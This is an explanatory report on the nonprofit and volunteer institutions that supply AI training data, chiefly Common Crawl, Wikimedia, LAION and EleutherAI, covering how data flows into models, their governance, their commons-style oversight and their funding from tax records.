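# Governance and Security of the Nonprofit and Volunteer Institutions That Supply AI Training Data

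## Which institutions supply the data, and how does it reach AI models?

Large AI models learn from trillions of words and billions of images. The companies that build the models gather part of this material themselves. Much of the rest comes from a few nonprofits and volunteer communities that publish their data for anyone to download free. Common Crawl, a US charity, copies more than two billion web pages in a typical month. Volunteers write and correct Wikipedia, and the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs its servers, publishes copies of the whole encyclopedia. LAION, a German association, is best known for a list of nearly six billion captioned images on the web. EleutherAI, a research institute, assembles text for training. It began in 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

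Each of these is a *data steward*, an organisation or community that collects, maintains or publishes a dataset others use. The two oldest, Wikipedia (2001) and Common Crawl (2007), were not created to supply an industry. Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl so that researchers without a search engine's resources could work with web data on a search engine's scale. It became central to AI more than a decade later, when Google used one of its crawls to train a model called T5 in 2019 and OpenAI used many more for GPT-3 in 2020. A company can download the data without paying the steward or telling anyone what it is building, so a steward may not know which commercial models use its data.

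### Stewards, hosts and refiners

These institutions have small staffs relative to how much others use their work. Common Crawl has about 18 people in 2026, and Baack (2024) counted only three in 2023 in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation. EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Wikimedia is far larger. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the year to June 2025 lists 394 employees and an estimated 265,188 volunteers. The employee count covers people whose wages the Foundation reports to the US tax authorities, so it probably leaves out staff in other countries. For LAION, the nearest figure to a headcount is the membership of its chat server, which an undated profile from Falling Walls, a Berlin science foundation, puts at over 25,000.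 Most of those members presumably do no maintenance work.

| Data steward | Legal form | Size | Main product | Where the files are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | US charity, a "501(c)(3)" in the tax code | About 18 staff | Roughly monthly copies of billions of web pages | Amazon Web Services |
| Wikimedia Foundation, with Wikipedia's volunteers | US charity, 501(c)(3) | 394 employees on the US return; about 265,000 volunteers | Monthly copies of Wikipedia and its sister projects | Its own data centres, with mirrors elsewhere |
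| LAION | German registered association (e.V.) | Chat community of over 25,000 | Lists of links to images and videos, with captions | Hugging Face |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit research institute, incorporated in 2023 | 15 staff and about a dozen regular volunteers | The Pile (2020) and the openly licensed Common Pile (2025) | Hugging Face |
| Internet Archive | US charity, 501(c)(3) | More than a trillion archived web pages | The Wayback Machine and scanned books | Its own data centres |

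The Internet Archive is the least typical of these institutions. It exists to preserve the web and lend books, and it does not package its holdings as training data, but others do. For example, HPLT, a European research project, has turned some of the Archive's web captures into multilingual training text.

Some stewards store their datasets on other organisations' machines. Common Crawl's archive, now more than 10 petabytes, is held in an Amazon Web Services region in northern Virginia under Amazon's sponsorship programme for open data. Hugging Face, a company that runs the most widely used website for sharing models and datasets, hosts data for LAION and EleutherAI. Neither company decides what the stewards collect, but anyone who downloads the files is trusting the host to store and deliver them unaltered. Wikimedia depends less on outside hosts because it runs two main data centres and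 five smaller ones that hold temporary copies for faster delivery.

Refiners take a steward's raw files, discard most of the content and publish the rest as a *derived dataset*, meaning one made by filtering or combining earlier datasets. Google made C4 this way from Common Crawl in 2019, Meta published the CCNet pipeline in the same year, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi followed with RefinedWeb in 2023. Hugging Face and EleutherAI each belong in both categories. Hugging Face released its own derived dataset, FineWeb, in 2024, and EleutherAI's Pile contains a filtered portion of Common Crawl. A fault in one crawl can therefore reach users through half a dozen datasets with different names and owners.

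### One page's route into a model

A page on a small museum's website, for example, starts its route to an AI model when CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, fetches it. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages and follows their links, and the collection of pages it copies is called a *crawl*.

CCBot cannot fetch everything, so Common Crawl ranks sites by their position in the web's network of links. Its main measure is harmonic centrality, which for a site x is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other sites y, where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to x's score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to x adds nothing. A single link from a national newspaper would raise the score considerably, because it shortens the path from every site that links to the newspaper. Baack points out that this method makes the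 pages of digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the crawl, and that the resulting crawl leans heavily towards English.

Before fetching the page, CCBot reads the site's robots.txt, a small file in which the owner lists what crawlers may copy. A refusal in this file is an *opt-out*, an instruction not to collect the site's pages or not to use them for AI. CCBot skips the pages an opt-out covers. When Baack did the research, Facebook and the *New York Times* were among the large sites that blocked most or all such copying.

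Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler captured 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts between 6 and 19 November. About a third of the addresses, 767.9 million, were new to the archive. Uncompressed, the crawl totals 382.14 tebibytes (TiB, about 1.1 trillion bytes each). It is still a sample of the web, and the crawler cuts off any file after 5 mebibytes. The limit was 1 mebibyte until March 2025, so a long document from an older crawl may stop in the middle.

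Common Crawl publishes what the museum's server sent back in three file formats:

- WARC files hold the complete response, including the page's code and the technical headers that came with it. Common Crawl describes them as immutable once written.
- WAT files hold metadata about the page, such as its headers and outgoing links.
- WET files hold only the plain text.

Common Crawl's compressed WARC files for November take up 87.78 TiB, the WAT files 14.26 TiB, and the WET files, which hold the plain text, 6.03 TiB. On average, the crawler stored about 190 kilobytes of uncompressed material for each page, and the plain text compresses to roughly three kilobytes. Most of what a crawler copies is code for displaying the page. Common Crawl also publishes an index of addresses, so a researcher can find a particular page without downloading everything else.

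Hardly anyone trains on these files directly. Common Crawl deliberately leaves in hate speech because some researchers study it, so developers first make a filtered dataset. To build C4, Google's engineers took the plain text from a single crawl, kept only lines that ended in a closing punctuation mark, dropped any page with a word from a list of obscenities, and deleted repeated passages. These rules would probably keep the history of the museum's building but remove its opening hours. Baack judged the popular filters simplistic because they target pornography and leftover menu text but miss much other harmful material. To build FineWeb, Hugging Face's engineers extracted the text themselves from the WARC files of 96 crawls, because the ready-made WET text contained too much menu text and other boilerplate.

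The lab that trains the model then applies its own filters. It may score each document for quality, remove duplicates across sources and decide how often to draw from each source. Software splits the remaining text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model to better predict each next token. Labs rarely publish full details of this stage. According to Baack, most labs that used Common Crawl started from someone else's filtered version rather than the raw files.

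Each party on this route trusts the one before it. The lab relies on the refiner's choices, the refiner relies on Common Crawl's files, and Common Crawl accepts whatever the museum's server returned on a day in November. *Provenance* is a record of where data came from and what was done to it. A derived dataset may keep the museum's web address beside its text, but the address is of little use later unless the lab keeps it too. *Data poisoning* means deliberately placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. The ordinary errors and rubbish of the web are not poisoning, because nobody put them there for that purpose.

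### Snapshot datasets and index datasets

Common Crawl's monthly archive is a *snapshot dataset*, which means it contains the content itself, as captured on a given date. If a museum rewrites its page in December, the November copy does not change.

Wikipedia reaches AI developers in the same form. A *dump* is a downloadable copy of a whole site's content at about one point in time. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page offers a complete copy of every public Wikimedia wiki, in the source text that editors type, together with data about each page. Wikipedia has more than 65 million articles across all languages. Universities and other organizations keep mirrors of the dumps, so users have a second place to get them and, at least in principle, a second copy to compare. If an editor removes a false sentence ten minutes after the page is copied, the sentence stays in that month's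 dump and in any model trained on it.

The Wikimedia Foundation decides when the dumps are published. In January 2026 it stopped publishing partial mid-month updates, leaving only monthly releases, and began to retire some older file types in favour of a new export format. The public work ticket, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026), includes a complaint from a user whose tools broke because nobody had announced the end of the mid-month files. A developer on the project conceded the point. The inconvenience was small and nobody suggested bad faith, but it shows how a routine choice inside one charity can affect people who have no formal relationship with it.

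An *index dataset* lists web addresses and descriptions, and users download the content themselves. The standard example is LAION-5B, which LAION released in March 2022. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022) describes how volunteers searched Common Crawl's WAT files for every image link with alternative text, the short description that web authors write for people who cannot see the picture. They found more than 50 billion candidates. They then downloaded the images and used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to convert each image and each caption into a vector, or list of numbers. For an image vector a and a caption vector b, the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which approaches 1 as the two point in the same direction. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26. This removed about nine in ten candidates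 and left 5.85 billion.

LAION then published a table. Each row lists an image's web address, caption, dimensions and some scores, including an estimated probability that the image is unsafe. The images themselves stay on millions of websites under their owners' copyright. LAION also wrote a program to download them, and Beaumont estimated that ten machines could download the full set in a week.

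This arrangement spares a small association the cost of storing billions of images, and it means that LAION does not itself distribute them. However, the dataset has no fixed content. Two labs that download it a year apart will get different collections, because some links will have stopped working and others will lead to a new picture that is still paired with the old caption. Anyone who controls a linked website can change the images that later users download from it.

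A partial remedy is the *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes. LAION computed hashes for the original images in early 2023, after researchers had shown that outsiders could exploit altered links. A user who downloads an image today can compute its hash and reject the image if the hash differs from LAION's. LAION also used the hashes after it withdrew the dataset in December 2023 over links to suspected child abuse images. It matched them against lists from child protection organisations, so it could remove bad links without anyone opening them (LAION, 2024). The revised version, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.53 billion pairs. A matching hash shows only that a file is the one LAION hashed, and a harmless change, such as a website recompressing its images, also produces a mismatch.

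LAION's *Open by default* page lists a newer collection, LAION-BVD, with 1.3 billion video addresses also taken from Common Crawl.

### How much do models depend on these sources?

In the best-known measure, Baack reviewed 47 text-generating language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them (64%) had used one or more filtered versions of Common Crawl. The true number may be higher, because the developers of some prominent models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, disclosed nothing about their training data. The count also excludes image generators and gives an obscure research model the same weight as the one behind ChatGPT. The figure is now historical, but Common Crawl still displays it near the top of its own description page in 2026, where readers could mistake it for a current one.

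Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's data is reported as both over 80% and 60%, and both figures come from OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model. OpenAI assembled about 499 billion tokens, of which 410 billion, or 82%, came from filtered Common Crawl. Training used 300 billion tokens, and OpenAI set the mix so that 60% of them came from Common Crawl, which means the model saw less than half of the Common Crawl text available. The 60% figure therefore better describes what the model learned from. Baack and Common Crawl both apply the larger figure to GPT-3's tokens without distinguishing the tokens assembled from those used in training.

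In the same table in OpenAI's paper, Wikipedia's three billion tokens made up 0.6% of the pool but 3% of the training mix, because OpenAI regarded Wikipedia as high-quality text and trained the model on it about three times. A source's size is therefore a poor guide to its influence, since a developer who trusts a small source will train on it repeatedly, including its mistakes.

Nobody appears to have repeated Baack's count for the models of 2025 and 2026, so the newer evidence is piecemeal. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) states that most large language models first train on very large generic collections such as Common Crawl or the Pile, but only as background and without a count. Developers who document their training data provide stronger evidence. The Allen Institute for AI (OLMo), the Swiss public institutions behind Apertus, and Nvidia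 (Nemotron) all did so in 2025, and all took most of their web text from Common Crawl, directly or through derived datasets such as FineWeb. Open models therefore still depend on Common Crawl, but they may be a poor guide to the largest commercial labs, because developers who publish everything also have the most reason to use free public data.

Much less is public about those labs' training data. A company can release a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, without releasing the data. LAION complained in 2024 that Llama, Mistral and Gemma were released this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run their own crawlers, which can collect fresher pages than a monthly archive holds. None of them publishes the share of its training text that still comes from Common Crawl. It is reasonable to guess that the share has fallen since GPT-3.

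A private crawler reduces a lab's reliance on Common Crawl's files but does little to reduce its reliance on Wikipedia, because it copies the same volunteer-written articles. Licences also tend to change how the data is delivered without changing who produces it. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners of the Foundation's commercial data service, alongside Google. The announcement concerns companies that use Wikimedia data to power their applications, which may mean search results or chatbot answers as much as training. Besides monthly snapshots, Wikimedia Enterprise sells a stream of every change as it happens, so a customer using the stream can receive a bad edit before any volunteer has had time to undo it.

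More publishers are opting out of public crawls, but this may do little to reduce the crawls' value. Common Crawl cites a 2025 paper from COLM, a conference on language modelling, which found that models lose almost no general knowledge when developers obey robots.txt. If that holds, much of what any one group of websites contributes is available elsewhere on the web, so the loss of the sites that have left is less worrying. The finding doesn't show what a developer would do without the crawl itself.

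Synthetic data, text that one AI model writes to train another, is the hardest of these changes to assess. It makes up a growing part of many training mixes, and a lab that generates its own mathematics or programming exercises needs less from the web. But much synthetic text starts from a crawled page. Part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset consists of Common Crawl documents that a language model has reworded or turned into questions and answers. If the museum's history of its building contained an error, the reworded version could repeat the error in different words, and comparing hashes would not link it to the original page.

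## Who decides what is collected, published and deleted?

Nobody outside Common Crawl votes on what it collects. Active Wikipedia editors help choose the Wikimedia Foundation's board and decide nearly everything about the articles. LAION probably has few members, though its legal form normally gives them a vote. EleutherAI's rules for choosing directors do not appear to be public. Using the data does not give AI companies a vote at Common Crawl or Wikimedia. Of the four institutions, only Wikimedia clearly gives a vote to the people whose work it publishes.

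| Data steward | Who chooses the board | Who can change the data | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Apparently the sitting directors | Staff | Crawl announcements, errata, periodic updates, tax returns |
| Wikimedia Foundation and Wikipedia | Editors and affiliated groups vote on up to half the seats; the board fills most of the rest | Almost anyone can edit; administrators delete pages | Page histories, deletion debates, board minutes |
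| LAION | The association's members, unless its statutes differ | Founders and project leads | Release notes and blog posts |
| EleutherAI | Unclear | Staff and project collaborators | Research papers, code and some chat discussions |

### Boards and votes

Common Crawl's *Our Team* page listed three directors in November 2025: Gil Elbaz as chairman, Eva Ho, and Michael Birnbach as treasurer. Birnbach was also head of finance and operations. Small charities often combine roles like this, but it left only Ho and Elbaz, the founder, outside the management. Six other people sat on an advisory board, but the directors held the legal authority. The site's menu linked to a mission statement, a privacy policy and terms of use, but not to bylaws or board minutes. The directors of a US nonprofit corporation without voting members normally choose their own successors, and Common Crawl appears to work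 this way.

Common Crawl's tax returns give some idea of how closely its board can supervise. The 2024 return, republished by the nonprofit finance website Siviq, lists Elbaz as working two hours a week and Ho one, both unpaid. Birnbach has a paid post of ten hours a week. Executive director Rich Skrenta and technology chief Greg Lindahl work full time, so they presumably make most decisions. The return also classes Common Crawl as a private operating foundation, a charity that typically depends on a few donors and runs its own programme instead of making grants. US law requires private foundations to disclose their donors' names, which most other charities can withhold, so outsiders can at least see who might have influence.

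Siviq's copy of the 2020 return lists Elbaz on the board alongside Carl Malamud, who campaigns for free access to public records, and the entrepreneur Nova Spivack. Malamud and Spivack had joined in 2008, according to Common Crawl, but neither is on the 2024 return. Two of the three board members were replaced just as the AI industry came to rely on the data, and as far as the public record shows, nobody outside the organization had a say in the change.

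The Wikimedia Foundation gives its volunteers more power, though less than people often assume. Its bylaws have allowed up to 16 trustees since a 2020 amendment. Editors and affiliated groups, such as national chapters, select up to eight, the board recruits up to seven for their expertise, and one seat is for Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales. Recent elections were open to people with roughly 300 edits and some recent activity, and about 6,000 voted in 2024. However, the Foundation has no legal members. The board formally appoints the people editors select, and it can remove them. In December 2015 it removed James Heilman, a doctor editors had elected that year. They elected him again in 2017.

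Volunteers, not the trustees, edit the encyclopedia. Almost anyone can change an article, and administrators chosen by other editors can delete or lock pages and block accounts. On the English Wikipedia, an elected Arbitration Committee rules on disputes that editors cannot settle among themselves. Each article's history shows who changed what and when, and old deletion debates stay online. The Foundation can override the volunteers when the law requires a removal. It also controls the software and the dumps, whose schedule it changed in 2026.

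LAION is an *eingetragener Verein*, or registered association, which under the German Civil Code normally needs at least seven members to register. By default, the members' assembly elects the executive board and can amend the statutes by a three-quarters majority, and a tenth of the members can demand a meeting. The statutes can change who elects the board and what share of members can demand a meeting. The default rules give ordinary members more formal power than anyone outside the board has at Common Crawl, but joining LAION's chat server does not make someone a member. LAION's *The network* page lists founders as its organisational, scientific and engineering leads. The Star's *The future of AI relies on a high school teacher’s free database* (2023) describes the organisational lead, Christoph Schuhmann, as a Hamburg schoolteacher working with a small team of volunteers. If the members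 and the leaders are mostly the same people, members' votes do little to constrain the leaders.

An early decision shows how much such a team can settle by itself. *LAION Roars*, a history of the project, recounts that the group coordinated on a Discord server from March 2021 and did not filter out objectionable content. LAION-5B included safety scores, which left whoever downloaded the images to decide what to filter. That was defensible for a research dataset, but the people in the pictures had no part in the choice.

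When EleutherAI was a group on a chat server, volunteers picked their own projects. When it incorporated in 2023, three researchers ran it: Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit. EleutherAI's researchers chose the sources in the Pile. The Pile's successor, the Common Pile, gives authors a limited say because it uses only public-domain and openly licensed work. People who attach an open licence agree to reuse in advance, although many did so before they had any reason to think about AI training.

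### How Common Crawl decides what to collect

Common Crawl makes most of its choices about individual pages in software, so its engineers' design decisions matter more than any board vote. The main crawl engineer told Baack that in August 2023 the crawler chose from a database of about 25 billion addresses. The crawler starts with each site's centrality score and adjusts it to favour pages not fetched recently. Sites with higher scores can also contribute more pages. About half of the addresses in each crawl come from earlier crawls.

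People choose the ranking formula and the size of the crawl. Between 2013 and 2016 Common Crawl relied mainly on lists of addresses from other organisations, especially the search engine blekko. The engineer joined in 2016 to reduce that dependence, and the staff chose the present ranking because they thought it resisted spam better than the alternatives. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would contain more junk. These technical judgements are sensible, but they also determine which communities' writing reaches AI models.

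Spam is the only case in which Common Crawl's staff watch the crawl and intervene by hand. In 2011 Common Crawl doubted that it should remove spam, since someone building a spam filter would need examples. It now tries to avoid spam, partly because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler. Few people would want a public consultation on spam, but requests for deletion are harder because site owners and data users want opposite things. In 2023 the director told Baack that if a human may read a page, a machine should be able to read it too. He objected to "ripping pages out of the internet" to change what a model does, and preferred controls at the point where people use the data. No board member has the job of representing publishers who disagree.

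### Ostrom's conditions for a governed commons

Political scientists have studied shared resources like these for decades. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders will ruin a shared pasture, because each one gains the full benefit of an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, showed that his argument applies to a pasture without rules. She documented irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had managed successfully, some of them for centuries. In 1990 she listed eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share.

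Four of them bear most directly on data stewards. The first is clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it. The second is monitoring of the resource's state and the users' behaviour by people who answer to the users. The third is graduated penalties, with mild ones for first or minor offences. The fourth is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. The other four are a fair match between what people take and what they contribute, inexpensive ways to settle disputes, official recognition of the group's right to organise, and layers of organisation for large systems.

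Any number of labs can copy a crawl without using it up. But *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites Ostrom and Charlotte Hess's 2007 argument that, although information may be inexhaustible, the work of storing, documenting and maintaining it is not. Companies can all depend on Common Crawl's 18 or so staff without helping them. The loss of site owners' permission is arguably a closer parallel to overgrazing. If AI companies' use of the data angers site owners, they may block the crawler, and everyone who uses the crawl would lose future copies of their pages.

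Common Crawl and LAION can each define their dataset, but both fall short on setting boundaries around its users. Anyone may use the data, and no defined group has the rights and duties of a user. Elbaz intended Common Crawl to be open in this way from the start.

Monitoring is partial. Common Crawl publishes statistics and errata about its crawls, but these do not cover how people use the data. The most important check on LAION came from outside researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, who reported the links to suspected child abuse images 21 months after LAION-5B's release. LAION's later checks with child protection organisations were also a form of monitoring, but they came late.

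Neither steward has much ability to impose graduated sanctions. Each can set terms for using its data but cannot take back a copy that someone has already downloaded. Wikipedia's administrators, by contrast, can warn an editor, block the account for a day, extend the block and eventually ban the person. These sanctions work because editors must return to the site to keep editing, while a lab may need to download a dataset only once.

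The people affected have little say in either body's rules, and disputes can be expensive. A German photographer who wanted his pictures out of LAION's dataset sued in 2023, and Hamburg's regional court dismissed the case in September 2024. A court is much slower and more expensive than the kind of forum Ostrom had in mind. Both stewards do easily meet one of her conditions, because the law recognises their right to organise.

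By these standards, Common Crawl and LAION offer open access to a resource that their users do not govern. This does not mean they are about to fail, since Ostrom drew her conditions from resources that users can exhaust, and Common Crawl has lasted 19 years without meeting most of them. The conditions are more useful for predicting which problems are likely, such as neglected maintenance or conflicts with people who never agreed to take part.

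Garrido-Merchán reaches a similar conclusion by comparing LAION-5B with Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers record speech and place it in the public domain. Both datasets are open, but Common Voice's contributors chose to give their recordings, while LAION-5B came with unresolved questions of consent, provenance and harmful content. Garrido-Merchán argues that a genuine commons would handle those questions through monitoring and graduated sanctions, which LAION-5B originally lacked, so a data commons needs more than openness.

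The general point is convincing, but the comparison supports it less than it appears to. Garrido-Merchán defines a commons-governed institution as one in which a specific community sets its own rules, but he credits Common Voice with voluntary contributions and open boundaries, and does not show that the speakers control Mozilla's decisions. The contrast is better evidence for the value of consent than for the value of self-government. Consent is also much easier to get from someone reading sentences into a microphone than from the owners of billions of existing images.

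### Mozilla's criticism and Common Crawl's changes

The fullest criticism of Common Crawl's governance is Baack's 2024 study for Mozilla, which found the organisation's lack of transparency at odds with its image of itself as a public resource. For years Common Crawl communicated with the public almost entirely through a blog, which mostly announced new crawls, and a mailing list, which mostly handled technical questions. Baack reviewed 376 mailing-list threads from January 2020 to October 2023, searched the archive back to 2011, and used eight threads on subjects such as the organisation's mission, its relations with AI developers and how well its data represents the web.

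Common Crawl has since moved towards several of Baack's recommendations. Its *About* page describes some of the changes, and *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) reports others.

| Baack's recommendation | Common Crawl's position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Be open about governance, finances and decisions on data | Names its directors, advisers and main funder, and posts updates; its site menu had no link to bylaws or minutes in late 2025 |
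| Create a formal way to make requests about the crawl | Launched an opt-out registry in 2025 |
| Let communities suggest pages that automatic ranking misses | Has taken suggestions in languages other than English through a public GitHub repository since December 2024 |
| Label languages and help users understand biases | Released a test set for language identification in 109 languages, with over 350,000 lines labelled by community annotators |
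| Require AI developers to credit Common Crawl | Neither the *About* page nor the update mentions such a requirement |

Baack's study may not have caused these changes, since Common Crawl was already hiring and rethinking its role when Baack conducted the interviews in 2023. The changes also increase outsiders' participation more than their control. For example, a Welsh speaker can now suggest a website, but Common Crawl's staff still decide how to rank it and how many of its pages to take.

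An opt-out registry puts publishers' refusals in one place, where Common Crawl and potentially its users can consult them, whereas robots.txt files are scattered across millions of sites. Skrenta writes that Common Crawl is still refining the registry with community feedback. Common Crawl therefore sets the terms with advice from outside. The registry gives publishers a clearer way to refuse, but its value depends on whether their content is then removed.

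AIPREF, short for AI Preferences, would let website owners, rather than Common Crawl, decide which uses of their pages to permit. It is a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for robots.txt. The group is developing a shared vocabulary for stating how others may use a page, and a way to attach the statement through robots.txt or the headers that a server sends with the page. Robots.txt by itself can only admit or exclude a crawler. Because linguists and AI labs download the same crawl, an owner who objects only to AI training has to withhold the site from both. Under AIPREF, the owner could allow search and refuse training.

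Such a preference would still be a request. If it were stated in a page's headers, it would remain in Common Crawl's WARC files but not in the plain-text WET files, so a lab working from the plain text would have to look it up elsewhere. Skrenta reports that Common Crawl participated actively in the AIPREF discussions in the second quarter of 2026. Anyone can join an IETF working group, and the groups seek rough consensus instead of holding formal votes. In practice, this process favours organisations that can pay someone to follow months of technical discussion, which a small museum probably cannot.

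### Founder control or wider representation

Small size is the best argument for founder control. Common Crawl's 2020 tax return on Siviq lists no highly paid employees, three unpaid directors and one main contractor, the engineer Sebastian Nagel. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Common Crawl's data that year. An organisation of that size could not have run elections, and requiring them might have ended the project. A small group can also act quickly, as LAION did when it withdrew its dataset after the Stanford report. And a committed founder gives an institution a steady purpose, as Elbaz, the only person to have been involved with Common Crawl throughout its existence, has done.

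It is also unclear who should vote. A single crawl covers tens of millions of hosts, whose owners include governments, newspapers, hobbyists and spammers. AI developers generally want more data, while many publishers want Common Crawl to hold less of theirs. A board elected by either group would probably neglect the other, and elections would give organised groups a reason to seek control of the board.

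Data users have a weaker claim to a vote than the people whose material is collected, because they can fix much of what they dislike, as Hugging Face did when it extracted the text itself for FineWeb. Site owners can refuse future crawls, but they need the steward's cooperation to remove old copies. People whose words or photographs appear on someone else's site have even less power, because they do not control its robots.txt file. They have the strongest case for representation, but they are also the hardest group to organise.

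An elected board is one of several possible remedies. Common Crawl could publish its bylaws and minutes, add directors who are neither staff nor close to the founder, and invite comments before it changes its rules on collection or deletion. It could also have someone outside the staff hear appeals when it refuses a removal request. Baack recommends similar measures, but not elections. An organisation with 18 staff could probably do most of this, while LAION's volunteers might manage only the publishing. In an emergency, a steward can withdraw harmful files at once, without consultation, and explain the decision afterwards.

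## Who pays for these institutions, and how secure is the money?

Gil Elbaz, who had sold an earlier company to Google, paid for Common Crawl almost alone for fifteen years. The Wikimedia Foundation relies mainly on donations from readers, and LAION and EleutherAI rely on grants and donated computing. AI companies have put money or computing power into all four. Common Crawl's funding is the easiest to study, because its tax returns name its large donors.

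### Common Crawl's accounts

Common Crawl files Form 990-PF, the tax return for private foundations, rather than the Form 990 that most US charities file. Its 2021 return, *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, lists what the foundation received and spent in every year since 2007. Later totals come from the 2023 return, Siviq's copy of the 2024 return, and the fundraising site Grantable's profile *Commoncrawl Foundation*, which is based on tax data. Grantable also lists the Elbaz Family Foundation's grants from 2020 onwards. Amounts below are in thousands of dollars, and a dash means the 2021 return gives only a total.

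| Year | Income | Spending | From the Elbaz Family Foundation | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 350 | 0 | – | – |
| 2008 | 400 | 203 | – | – |
| 2009 | 0 | 267 | – | – |
| 2010 | 275 | 216 | – | – |
| 2011 | 300 | 228 | – | – |
| 2012 | 243 | 292 | – | – |
| 2013 | 371 | 396 | – | – |
| 2014 | 391 | 403 | – | – |
| 2015 | 250 | 282 | – | – |
| 2016 | 250 | 236 | – | – |
| 2017 | 200 | 275 | – | – |
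| 2018 | 170 | 225 | – | – |
| 2019 | 160 | 154 | – | – |
| 2020 | 75 | 129 | 75 | 0 |
| 2021 | 330 | 151 | 330 | 0 |
| 2022 | 451 | 170 | 450 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,298 | 600 | 500 | 798 |
| 2024 | 1,468 | 1,327 | 500 | 968 |

In the spending column, figures before 2020 cover only "qualifying distributions", the tax term for money a foundation pays out for its charitable purpose, while figures from 2020 on cover all expenses. The two measures differed by about $9,000 in 2021. The 2021 return gives two spending figures for 2018, $225,292 and $170,000. The lower one equals that year's income, so somebody may have copied the wrong number.

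Common Crawl received $3.76 million in its first fifteen years. Microsoft gave $155,000 of that in two gifts around the middle of the period, and nearly all the rest came from the Elbaz foundation. Common Crawl received nothing in 2009. Its next-lowest year was 2020, when it took in $75,000 and covered the rest of its costs from savings.

Companies began giving on a larger scale in 2023. The Common Crawl Foundation's return for that year lists $250,000 each from OpenAI and Anthropic, $100,000 from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, $50,000 from the search company DuckDuckGo and $25,000 from the Allen Institute for AI. Another $100,000 came from a donor-advised fund at Stanford University, an account through which a private donor can give anonymously. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $250,000 again, as did the Schmidt Foundation. Several smaller donors also gave that year,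 including Hugging Face with $25,000 and Microsoft with $20,000. In both years the two AI labs together gave as much as the Elbaz foundation. The gifts listed by name come within about $10,000 of total contributions in each year, so no large cash donor is missing.

Common Crawl spent most of the new money on staff and consultants. Together with payroll taxes and benefits, they made up about 83% of its spending in 2024, and consultants alone cost $488,261. It also spent $64,642 on travel and conferences and $48,601 on events. The return has no separate line for security or for checking the data, though staff and consultants may well do some of that work.

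Amazon's free storage of the archive is probably the largest contribution to Common Crawl, but it does not appear in the accounts. The section for non-cash gifts in the 2023 return is blank, which is normal because the tax form generally excludes donated services. Amazon's list price for storing very large volumes has long been about 2.1 cents per gigabyte per month. At that price, 10 petabytes would cost roughly $2.5 million a year, before any charge for downloads. The true value may be much lower, since a customer of that size could negotiate a discount or move old crawls to cheaper storage. Even at half the list price, Amazon would be Common Crawl's largest supporter. Common Crawl itself spent $68,728 on hosting in 2024.

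### The dispute over AI companies' gifts

In November 2025 *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, mainly into whether Common Crawl had misled publishers about removing their content. Reisner also suggested that the foundation had become "cozier with the AI industry". Skrenta (2025) replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* that AI companies' donations were "a small fraction of our overall operating needs" and that no donor had any control over what Common Crawl collects, publishes or removes.

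The tax returns do not support the first claim if "operating needs" means cash. The two labs' gifts equalled 39% of income and 83% of spending in 2023, and 34% of income and 38% of spending in 2024. However, Skrenta had told Reisner that Common Crawl costs "millions of dollars" to run, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The returns show far less spending than that, so he may have been counting the free hosting. If hosting is worth $2.5 million, the labs' gifts equalled about 13% of the total cost in 2024, a fairly small fraction. But most of the support would then come from Amazon, which trains its own AI models, so counting the hosting makes Common Crawl look more dependent on the industry.

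The claim about control cannot be right for every donor, since Elbaz chairs the board and his family foundation is the largest cash donor. It is more plausible for the AI companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a director on the board in the 2024 return, and there is no public evidence that either attached conditions to its money. But such conditions would not appear on a tax return, and even without them, a director who hopes that a lab will renew its gift has a reason to avoid annoying it, even if the lab never asks for anything.

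The returns are also slow to appear. Common Crawl's chief financial officer signed its 2024 return in November 2025, so the public may learn of a gift almost two years after Common Crawl received it.

### Wikimedia's donations and reserves

The Wikimedia Foundation spends well over a hundred times as much as Common Crawl. Its audited accounts for the year to June 2024 show revenue of $185.4 million, of which $168.2 million came from cash donations. It ended that year with net assets of $271.6 million, of which donors had restricted only $5.7 million. Impala's *Wikimedia Foundation Inc*, a profile based on the tax return, puts spending at $178.6 million, so the net assets equal about 18 months of costs. A separate Wikimedia Endowment raises money for the long term.

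The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported that the Wikimedia Foundation had record revenue in the year to June 2025. *Editor strikes and Wikipedia might*, a newsletter from the digital agency Beutler Ink, reported that revenue rose by $20 million and assets by $25 million.

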